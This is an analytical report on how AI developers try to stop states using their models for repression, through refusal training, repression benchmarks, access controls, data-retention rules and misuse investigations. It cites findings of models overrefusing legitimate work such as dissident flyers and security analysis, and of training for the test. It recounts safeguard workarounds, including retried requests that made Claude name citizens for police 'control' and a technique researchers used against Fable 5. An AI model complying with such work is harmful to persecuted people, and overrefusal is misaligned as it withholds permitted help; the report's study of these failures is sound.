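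The meaning of "jurisdiction" can be disputed too. Israel's Unit 8200 stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Israel has long denied that its human rights treaty obligations extend to the occupied territories, while the International Court of Justice has held that they do. A vendor with a "domestic" limit would have to take a side in that dispute to know whether its rule applied to the recordings.

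The standard policies protect more people than these special terms do. Anthropic's ban on tracking covers "a person" anywhere, and OpenAI's ban on profiling has no geographical limit. Foreigners therefore lose the most protection when a developer replaces its public rules with a government contract, and they will probably never see its terms.

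## Training models to refuse repressive work

A ministry that breaks a usage policy faces no consequences until somebody notices. A model trained to refuse could stop some of the work when it is requested, even if the developer doesn't know who is asking. Neither Pegasus nor the interception equipment in Iran and Myanmar could refuse a request.

### From a written principle to a refusal

Developers begin by writing down how the model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from Claude. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec.

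Writing down a principle does not by itself change a model. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing and code, and at that stage it does not reliably refuse any kind of request. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic then trains the model further to make its behaviour fit the constitution.

One way to train a model to refuse repressive work is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2022, according to the Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*. A developer might start with the principle that the model should not help persecute political opponents. The developer collects requests that test the principle, such as one to name everybody in photographs of a banned march. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on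 the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principle better. The developer uses these choices to train a scoring program, and adjusts the model until its answers score well.

Anthropic also hires people through outside platforms to choose between answers, check them for safety and try to provoke bad ones. It tests versions of the model at various points during training.

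After enough training, the model should also refuse requests unlike any it has seen, though it has learned a tendency rather than a fixed rule. The training doesn't remove the model's ability to do the work, so a state with its own copy may be able to train the refusals away.

Developers add further protection around the model, such as standing instructions that it receives before the user's request. Anthropic found that the safety instructions used on its own website improved how its Mythos 5.1 model handled harmful requests. But a customer that connects its own software to a model usually writes the standing instructions itself, so a ministry's system may lack the safety instructions.

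Separate filters can also check requests or answers. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 occasionally helped with extreme requests, including some for biological weapons, and that its filters concentrate on such dangers. Whether a model refuses a request for a database of protesters therefore probably depends more on its own training.

### What the documents ask of a model

The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage that tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether people gained their power fairly, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether they use it openly. An interior ministry in a closed autocracy would do badly on all three. But the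 constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a special model for a government could follow different rules.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits uses of OpenAI's models such as persecution and mass surveillance. It also commits OpenAI to not letting anyone use them to manipulate people or erode civic participation. The ban on mass surveillance is not limited to domestic surveillance, unlike the one in OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War. However, these are promises about how the company will train and deploy its models, not instructions for how a model should answer a particular request.

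The two companies differ on how far a model should follow its own conscience. The constitution encourages Claude to refuse when its values are at stake. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own idea of what is good for society.

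### The argument from cooperating people

The case for training models to refuse starts from the fact that repression takes a lot of staff. People have to read the messages, keep the files, translate the intercepted calls and make the arrests. Some of them refuse, work slowly, warn the target or talk to reporters afterwards, and a ruler who expects this has to be more careful about what he orders. AI can now do part of the work. If the model obeys every instruction, the ruler no longer needs the people who might have refused, and the check they provided is lost. Developers should therefore train models to refuse what a decent official would refuse.

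*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a similar argument. Coup leaders have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least stand aside, but a small group with advanced AI might need far fewer of them.

Some people do refuse repressive work, but it is easy to exaggerate how many. Security services choose recruits for their loyalty, and most dictatorships have found enough willing staff. Still, a few unwilling people can matter a great deal. Much of what outsiders know about Morocco's use of Pegasus comes from a former intelligence officer who described it to reporters, and a model doing his job would probably not have disclosed it.

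A Chinese unit has already cut its teams of analysts to a single office, which is some evidence that AI can replace staff. Arrests still need police officers, so AI removes the human check on some parts of repression sooner than on others.

Even if both premises hold, a model's refusal can only partly replace a person's. An official who refuses may know what happens to the people in the files, while a model may be given only a spreadsheet. The official can also resign or leak information, and his superiors then have to find somebody else, whereas a user can retry a refused request within seconds. Copies of a model share the same training, so both a reliable refusal and a reliable way around it work in every office that uses the model.

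### Who should decide what is repressive

Andrew Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), gives arguments for and against such refusals. Opponents can argue, as Anthropic's critics did about its contract, that elected officials should decide how to use a tool. A model also often has too little context to distinguish repressive requests from ordinary ones. An official's request for help to "streamline content moderation workflows", for example, could serve ordinary administration or censorship. A model that refused everything open to abuse would be useless for most government work.

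This is a good argument against refusing ambiguous requests from a democratic government. It is much weaker when the request names dissidents to track, because the model then needs little context to identify the harm. Hall thinks both sides are partly right. He wants models to recognise what they are helping to build, and laws, contracts and democratic institutions to determine what the models should do about it.

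A model trained to disobey on moral grounds might also resist its developer when its own judgement is wrong. The constitution tries to prevent this by putting human oversight ahead of Claude's other ethical aims. Claude may decline to take part in something, but should not sabotage the people supervising it. This reduces the danger, but it also means that Claude can respond to repression only by declining and explaining why.

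Refusals also offer little protection against the people who control the model. In his newsletter, Free Systems, Hall writes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. He concludes that restraining them requires rules and institutions outside the model. He may overstate what an official with only an ordinary account can do, but an AI company can retrain the model.

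### What the tests have found

Researchers test refusals by sending a model requests for repressive work and counting how many it helps with. The results depend heavily on which requests they choose.

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 585 prompts about subjects such as surveillance, censorship and war crimes, referring to 34 countries. It left out requests that could plausibly be innocent. An automatic grader decided whether each answer did what the prompt asked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 6% of the surveillance prompts and 3% of the censorship prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 16% and 8%, and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, with 36% and 44%.

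Pandey and colleagues also report success rates of 97% to 98% for Mistral-7B in some categories, but only under deliberate attack. Even the lower figures should be read with some caution, because about a fifth of the prompts ask for an opinion instead of practical help and the models date from 2023 to 2025.

Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, studied only surveillance. Between March and May 2026, they sent 110 requests to the free public version of ChatGPT, each in a new session without logging in. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 requests that tried to get around refusals (73%).

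Among the plain requests, ChatGPT helped with all four that combined several kinds of surveillance and six of seven about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks. It helped less often with requests about disinformation and censorship (four of 11) and automated surveillance systems (two of seven). In one case ChatGPT said it could not help to identify or suppress dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would find the organisers of a protest.

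Hussain and Vincent also found that automatic graders missed code in some refusals. Four answers declined the request but still included code for a narrower or safer version of it, and the graders rated all four as largely harmless. Counting refusals can therefore overstate how much help a model withholds.

The 60% figure describes results on Hussain and Vincent's own set of requests, not how often ChatGPT helps with the surveillance requests it receives. They built the set to explore what ChatGPT would produce, ran each plain request once before any retry, and relied on one person's judgement for the main results. The plain requests also asked for only a single paragraph or a piece of code, far less than a working surveillance network requires. Hussain and Vincent acknowledge that much of the information is available elsewhere, but argue that ChatGPT gathers it in one place and answers follow-up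 questions, which would help a state with few engineers more than one with many.

The two studies are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. Hussain and Vincent applied the grader that Pandey and colleagues had used, and it rated 57% of the plain requests as successful, compared with 16% for GPT-4o on the earlier surveillance prompts. The choice of requests probably explains most of the gap, though ChatGPT may also have become more permissive. Hussain and Vincent included jobs that could be legitimate, such as running face recognition on 500 cameras at once, while Pandey and colleagues tried to exclude such requests.

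Hall found a similar pattern when he put 138 scenarios to five leading models in March 2026. The scenarios ranged from open requests for help with repression to routine programming jobs on software plainly built for it. Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their grades against human ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, while xAI's Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

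All five models complied with the programming jobs almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to improve code for identifying and disrupting political dissidents, but Hall calls this a very rare refusal.

A later version of the test covered 20 models and 103 scenarios that Hall had kept back. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the scores from the public leaderboard on 20 July 2026. These are some of them:

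| Model | Developer | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai, China | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

A developer's home country does not determine how often its model resists, since a Chinese model ranked near the top and an American one came last. Capability does not guarantee resistance either. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on a standard programming test, but Gemini resisted more than four times as many of Hall's scenarios.

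The July scores do not show how much models had improved since March. According to Live in the Future, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 71% of the scenarios in one group of programming tasks, although it had complied with almost all such tasks in March. The July tasks were probably easier to recognise as harmful. The article's account of direct requests is also unreliable, because it says Llama 4 Maverick refused all of them but gives it an overall score of zero.

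Scores can also rise because a developer trains its model for the test. Anthropic now has its own measure, "Undermining liberal democracy", which was inspired by Hall's test and covers coup planning, election tampering and politically motivated surveillance. One model plays the user in simulated conversations and another grades Claude's conduct. Free Systems reports that Anthropic also trains Claude on the Dictatorship Eval, but the system card mentions only evaluation. Training on such scenarios could make Claude better at refusing repressive work in general, or only at passing similar tests. Hall wants future scenarios kept secret for this reason.

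### Why repressive work is hard to recognise

Most of the work inside a surveillance system is ordinary office work, and the code may be almost the same as code written for legitimate uses. A police force that translates intercepted calls may be investigating a kidnapping or listening to an opposition party. A database that links names, addresses and phone numbers can serve a bank, a hospital or a secret police force. Face matching can unlock a phone or identify somebody at a demonstration.

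Whether the work is repressive often depends on who is targeted, whether there is a warrant and what happens to people afterwards, and the user may never mention any of this. Large software projects also involve many small jobs, such as fixing a search function or speeding up a database, and each may look harmless to a programmer or a model that sees nothing else. ChatGPT answered all four plain requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, which suggests that a model may miss the overall purpose even when the parts appear together.

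Training could help with some of this. The software in Hall's programming tests showed its purpose openly, so a model that checked what it was working on would have had good reason to stop. A model could also ask what an unclear system is for, or do the job while warning the user about it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in one of Hall's tests. But a warning restrains only a user who might have doubts, and a state contractor can lie about the system's purpose. The model cannot check the contractor's answer by visiting the office or interviewing the people listed in the database.

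### The cost of refusing too much

Developers could accept fewer doubtful requests, but many of the people they turned away would be doing legitimate work. Strict filters in other fields give some idea of how much legitimate work this could block. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. The model had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed the work to an older model.

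Live in the Future describes a more serious case from July 2026. After an automated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attacker's commands. The models' safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines and completed the analysis. Surveillance rules with the same flaw could obstruct the Citizen Lab or Amnesty International, whose technicians must take spyware apart to learn what it does.

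The same article argues that training a model to refuse a dictator also makes it less useful to everyone else, and that no developer has yet avoided this. It cites Claude Fable 5's resistance score of 91% as evidence, but that score comes entirely from authoritarian scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. Anthropic, the model's developer, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. With Opus 4.8, however, Anthropic reduced both cooperation with misuse and needless refusals compared with the previous Opus model, which suggests that better training can reduce the trade-off.

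A test of refusals should therefore include legitimate requests that resemble repressive ones, such as a court's request to redact witnesses' names or a journalist's request to map a minister's companies. A high refusal rate would then be a good result only if the model still helped the court and the journalist.

### Refusals that help the censor

A model can also refuse requests from the people a government wants to silence. China requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied which political requests ten models refuse. The models came from China, the United States and the open-weight community. In one experiment, they set the same request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to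 refuse when the setting was China.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied whether a request expressed an opinion or helped people act together, and whether it supported or opposed the government. They found that the prospect of collective action affected refusals more than the request's political stance did. The Chinese-developed models often refused to help organise even peaceful rallies in favour of the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese internet censorship, which often leaves criticism online but removes posts that could bring people onto the streets. However, the models were less selective than the censors, since they also refused some criticism that could not organise anybody.

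The comparison within each model is stronger evidence than a ranking of countries. Liu and colleagues report that the overall difference between Chinese and American models depends on which models they include. They also cannot tell whether the pattern came from Chinese regulation, training data or other choices by the developers. The pattern appeared in open-weight models, so some of the restrictions may remain when someone runs a model in another country.

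Western models can also favour governments that censor. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders in different countries. According to the Board's *An Export We Don't Want*, five of the countries enforced laws against criticising the authorities and were rated Not Free by Freedom House. Another five were rated Free and had no such laws or did not enforce them. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

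The user in these tests was in Australia, and most of the computers running the models were in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws were not an obvious reason to refuse. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when it declined to write a protest flyer. Some models claimed to have a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is unreliable.

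This may happen without anyone intending harm. A model could have absorbed censored writing during training, or learned to be careful because protesting against the Saudi government is more dangerous than protesting against the British one. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often mentioned the legal and physical risks. The Oversight Board used a small number of prompts and says it cannot identify the cause. Whatever the cause, a refusal denies help to a dissident in exile who needs a flyer and takes nothing away from the government she criticises.

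An overall refusal rate does not show whether a model restrains a police state or protects it, because it counts refusals to help the police and refusals to help dissidents alike. A developer would have to test both kinds of request, checking that its model declines to track the organisers of a march and still helps them write their leaflet. The Oversight Board also asks developers to publish government demands that affect their models' answers and to tell users when a law or official pressure caused a refusal. Users could then tell whether a refusal came from a safety rule or from government censorship.

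## Deciding who gets access and where the model runs

Models often fail to recognise repressive work, so a developer may prefer to keep a country's security service from getting access to the model. The developer can decline to serve that country, check who is behind an account, or keep the model on machines it controls so that it can detect and stop misuse.

### Countries and owners

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish lists of the countries where they offer their models. According to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), Anthropic excluded companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran even before it tightened its rules in September 2025. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either.

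These lists can include autocracies. OpenAI, for example, serves the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which Freedom House rates Not Free. Anthropic bases its exclusions on "legal, regulatory, and security risks", and a friendly autocracy may pose few of these to an American company.

A country list also does not cover a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an excluded country, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an excluded country. If a Beijing company owns a Dubai holding company that owns 60% of a Singapore software firm, Anthropic will not serve the software firm. A 40% stake would fall below the threshold, but Anthropic could still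 refuse if the stake gave the Beijing company control.

Anthropic's block was new in covering Chinese-owned firms outside China. The country lists had already limited sales to China, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the block the first such limit by a US AI company.

Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers want. It also fears that they will use Claude to improve competing models, so the rule serves commercial and national security aims as well as human rights. Perhaps for that reason, the rule only roughly identifies who does repressive work. It excludes a Chinese-owned toy maker in Germany but would probably have missed the consultant behind Mali's phone surveillance platform, because a lone consultant has no parent company to check.

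### Checking who the customer is

A developer can estimate a user's location from an internet address, phone number or payment card. But a user can route the connection through another country and borrow a phone number and payment card. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, yet it has linked one account to a municipal cyber police unit there.

Even a developer under legal orders may be unable to tell which users it must exclude. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

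Nationality is harder to check than a company's registered address, and knowing it would not help much, since a passport does not show whether its holder works for the secret police. The developer needs to know the user's employer and purpose, which it usually learns only from a contract or an investigation. Strict identity checks would also deter some of the people whom repressive states pursue. An exile writing leaflets against her government may not want to give an AI company her passport, particularly if the police could later demand a copy.

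Customers can also use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. The cloud provider usually handles the contract and payment, so the developer relies on the provider's checks. A customer may also build the model into a product whose users never open an account with the developer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control such indirect access under the June order, including access through internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a restricted model. To keep out a police force, a developer would need every company in the chain to make equivalent checks, even though some earn money from each extra user.

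### Four places to run a model

The model's location affects how much the developer can learn about a customer and how quickly it can cut the customer off.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What the developer can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Requests and answers, unless it has agreed not to keep them | Any account, at once |
| A partner's cloud | Often less, because the partner's staff may do the monitoring | The model, though it may need the partner's help to close one account |
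| A data centre in the customer's country | Potentially as much as on its own service, if it operates the system and the contract allows | The customer's access, as long as it controls the logins or the machines |
| An isolated government installation | Only what the customer shares | Nothing remotely, but it can withhold new versions |

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its own API for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain requests, answers and the results of automatic screening. When customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud instead, only authorised Microsoft employees may read the requests that automatic tools flag, and a manager has to approve their access.

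OpenAI, for example, runs models for UAE customers inside the country. Its *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* says that the processors that generate answers are in the UAE, but logins, routing and analytics may still take place elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore probably block a customer without needing access to the machines in the UAE. It is developing options that keep more of the processing local, which could weaken that control. In August 2026 the local service offered only GPT-5.2, so a ministry that wanted OpenAI's newest models had to accept processing abroad.

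An isolated installation has no outside connection, which suits classified work. The model's trained refusals still operate there, but the developer cannot see when somebody gets around them. The developer can still refuse to supply the next version, and this threat is stronger when models are improving quickly.

### What data-retention exemptions do to monitoring

Hospitals, banks and other customers with sensitive data often do not want a developer to keep it. OpenAI offers approved customers "zero data retention", which means it discards requests and answers after processing them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its staff then cannot review the content, and that its existing safety systems evaluate each interaction separately.

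A filter that examines requests one at a time makes it easy to hide a project by dividing it up. A ministry's programmers might ask for a tool to collect public posts on Monday, a way to match usernames to phone numbers on Tuesday, and a map of home addresses on Wednesday. An investigator reading all these requests would have good reason to ask what the ministry was building, but the filter might pass each of them.

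OpenAI has previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect patterns across interactions without letting staff read them. It could reduce this problem, but staff who cannot read the requests may still struggle to tell a police database from a hospital's.

According to *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026), Anthropic once let large customers negotiate zero data retention, but it insisted on keeping data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days for safety reviews. This put off some large businesses.

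A bank has a good case for an exemption, but exempting an interior ministry gives up much of the advantage of hosting the model, because the developer can still close the account but will seldom learn that it should. OpenAI has to approve each exemption, so it could refuse them to police and intelligence agencies. Microsoft could do the same on its cloud, where approved customers can avoid human review of flagged requests.

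### OpenAI's projects in the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The partners include the Emirati AI company G42 and the American companies Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The agreement also included Emirati investment in US data centres and the use of OpenAI's tools in the UAE's government, schools and hospitals. G42 pays for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first fifth of the cluster was still due to open that year.

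G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti reported in February that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government, tuned to the local dialect and perhaps with restrictions on content. One person who worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line.

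On the same day, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) set limits on such local versions. The Model Spec's bans on persecution and mass surveillance apply to all of them. OpenAI also promises to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons, and not to let local adaptation change the balance of facts. But these two promises cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so they may not apply to a version built for officials. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI barred localisation from overriding its more important principles in consumer products, but made an exception for "legal compliance". That exception could be wide in a country whose rulers make the law without elected opposition.

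OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026. Under one, its models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules, beginning with food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to a rule, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Others cover the state oil company, ADNOC, and the sovereign investor Mubadala. OpenAI also agreed to work with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, for five years to bring its models to government, businesses and education.

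Checking food permits is far from repression, and tying decisions to written rules might make officials less arbitrary. The five-year agreement is more worrying because it covers government in general. The official announcement, published in Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), mentions no limits on police use, no right for OpenAI to inspect records and no conditions for ending the service. Such terms may exist, since OpenAI's usage policy requires the company's approval for police and intelligence work, but people in the UAE cannot read them.

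### Influence or dependence

OpenAI argues that few countries can build frontier models themselves and that it can help the others get access responsibly, in coordination with the US government. A stronger argument for engagement is that OpenAI keeps some control over what officials can do with a service it operates. It would have no such control if they ran another developer's open-weight model instead.

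But the arrangement also gives the UAE influence over OpenAI. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares from existing shareholders in October 2025, which gives the UAE less influence than new funding would. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds are discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, which could provide that new funding. If OpenAI caught an Emirati security agency misusing its models, it would have to confront a government whose national security adviser chairs G42, OpenAI's local partner, possibly while asking that government's funds for money.

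OpenAI may also need the state's physical protection. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. Reuters reported in September that planners wanted to replace the single campus with smaller, fortified sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). The planners were considering air defences and putting the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the plan.

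The UAE needs American models and chips for its ambitions, so the dependence is mutual. But OpenAI's influence is only useful if it can cut off one agency without leaving the country, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. Separate accounts and contracts for each agency would make that possible. If OpenAI could only threaten to withdraw altogether, the government might reasonably ignore the threat, because OpenAI would lose so much by leaving. Telecom operators that needed a state licence were in a similar position.

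### What a host government can demand

A government with power over a developer's local office, employees or servers can order the company to hand over records or block certain answers, and enforce the order with fines, closure or arrests. Anthropic's argument that Chinese law can compel Chinese companies therefore also applies to an American developer's operations in Abu Dhabi, though the Emirati police would have no power over its headquarters.

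The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* also lists non-binding standards, investment, purchasing and informal pressure as ways governments can intervene. The Emirati government is a lawmaker, a major customer and, through state-linked funds, an investor, so it can influence OpenAI without issuing a formal order.

*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a Global Network Initiative discussion among companies, academics and campaigners about government demands on hosted models. AI companies may hold users' requests, entire conversations and information inferred from them. An AI agent connected to a person's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords. What a government can get depends on whether the company keeps the data and can link it to a particular user.

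Police can also run a "reverse search", in which they ask an AI company who entered a particular prompt. In one US case, a ChatGPT user shared his prompts with an undercover agent in an anonymous chat, and the government used them to ask OpenAI who he was. Abdalla considers that demand properly limited and notes that it helped solve a child safety case. An authoritarian government could use the same technique to find everyone who asked for help with a leaflet about the king.

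Logs that help a developer catch a police officer misusing its model can also help the police find a dissident. A developer could keep detailed logs for government accounts and much less for ordinary users, but this would miss officials who use ordinary accounts. It could also keep the logs outside the customer's country. Under OpenAI's arrangement in the UAE, however, businesses and universities that want the model to run locally must also store their conversations, files and backups there. This may bring a student's chats within reach of the Emirati authorities. Encryption could help, depending on how OpenAI implements it and who holds the keys.

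### The June 2026 export controls

A developer's own government can restrict access much faster than the developer usually does. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model.

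The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to find several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, but still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also flags harmless programming requests more often.

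On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still coordinating with the government on giving access to more Mythos 5 partners. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

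The order cut off every foreign state customer of these models at once, but also foreign human rights groups and everybody else. It was meant to protect computer security, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the government considered how states might use the models against their critics.

A developer's own government can also push it towards an authoritarian customer. OpenAI developed Stargate UAE in close coordination with the US government and thanked President Trump for making it possible. A developer that later wanted to withhold its models from an Emirati security agency might have to resist pressure from the US government as well as the UAE's. Anthropic has promised to share its misuse reports with US government partners before publishing them. Officials could use the early notice to protect victims, but they would also know when a report was about to embarrass an ally.

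## Detecting state misuse and banning accounts

Country lists and identity checks let some police officers through, so a developer also has to look for state users among its existing customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published reports on apparent government users they found this way, including what the users asked for and some of what the models refused.

### From a warning sign to a ban

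Detection often starts with the classifiers that screen requests and answers. Anthropic also uses probes, detectors that typically read the model's internal activity.

Many requests are so ordinary that software can't determine whether they are abusive. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a meaningful share of the threat activity the company sees falls into a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating text, changing code or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

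Human investigators can supply some of the missing context by reading an account's requests together, comparing them with public information and looking for other accounts that use the same infrastructure. State users sometimes identify themselves. According to Anthropic, one person who compiled files on religious leaders told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Users at three Iranian propaganda bodies named their institutions and job titles in conversation, and some of their documents carried official branding.

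Tips also come from other companies. OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious activity in Kenya by people who had returned to OpenAI's service after it acted against them. Anthropic then found an account producing political tweets in batches of 50, written to look like the opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved, but a similar tip could expose a police unit that moves from one developer to another.

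If the investigators find misuse, the company may ban the whole organisation behind the accounts, develop new detection methods and send identifying details, such as web addresses, to other companies or the authorities. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers. That figure does not measure how many state surveillance users the company has caught.

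### China's security offices

The surveillance chapter of Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between January and July. Several came from China.

Three linked accounts were used for what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. One apparently belonged to a municipal cyber police unit. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to collect online posts, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The unit also followed "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", an overseas account that republishes protest footage and censored news from China.

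The second user appears to have been a police academy student. Claude refused to produce a weekly stability report, but when the user asked again, it wrote guidance naming 10 private citizens for the police to "control". The guidance grouped them by the action police should take, such as stopping them from filing complaints with higher authorities, summoning them for coercive "talks" or monitoring their movements and communications.

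The third account belonged to a local state security bureau, which used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. The bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. It also wrote a manual so that colleagues could repeat the procedure. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards performed unevenly across the three accounts. Claude refused at first and then complied in one case, and in another it complied over many sessions without anyone intervening.

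Using a separate group of accounts focused on religious affairs, a single operator had Claude turn material in several languages into files on Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Every file had a place for "grab handles", an official term for weaknesses the authorities can use as leverage. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings. This office had replaced many teams of analysts and was producing thousands of investigations a month.

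Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran another operation. The operation's system passed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day through Claude, which scored them for political sensitivity, rewrote them in official vocabulary and put them into briefings for officials. Some of the briefings recommended enforcement actions that only a state could carry out.

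Claude took a more direct part in the operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria. The user gave it messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and Claude picked out people who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money or separated from their families. The user did not speak Arabic, so Claude wrote recruitment messages in the Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The user offered people money to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army.

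China regards those units as terrorists, and many governments would try to recruit informants near an armed group they feared. But the user also located Uyghur businesses in Syria and planned to silence Uyghur journalists in exile by having many accounts report them to social media companies at once. Claude declined several requests for help with covert interrogation and with large numbers of fake personas.

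### Iranian units, the Malian platform and a vendor's pilot

Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two linked units in Iran, and has high confidence that both were associated with the country's paramilitary domestic security bodies. One unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it selected 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. It also had Claude build a web interface for Arman, a central system that stores each person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

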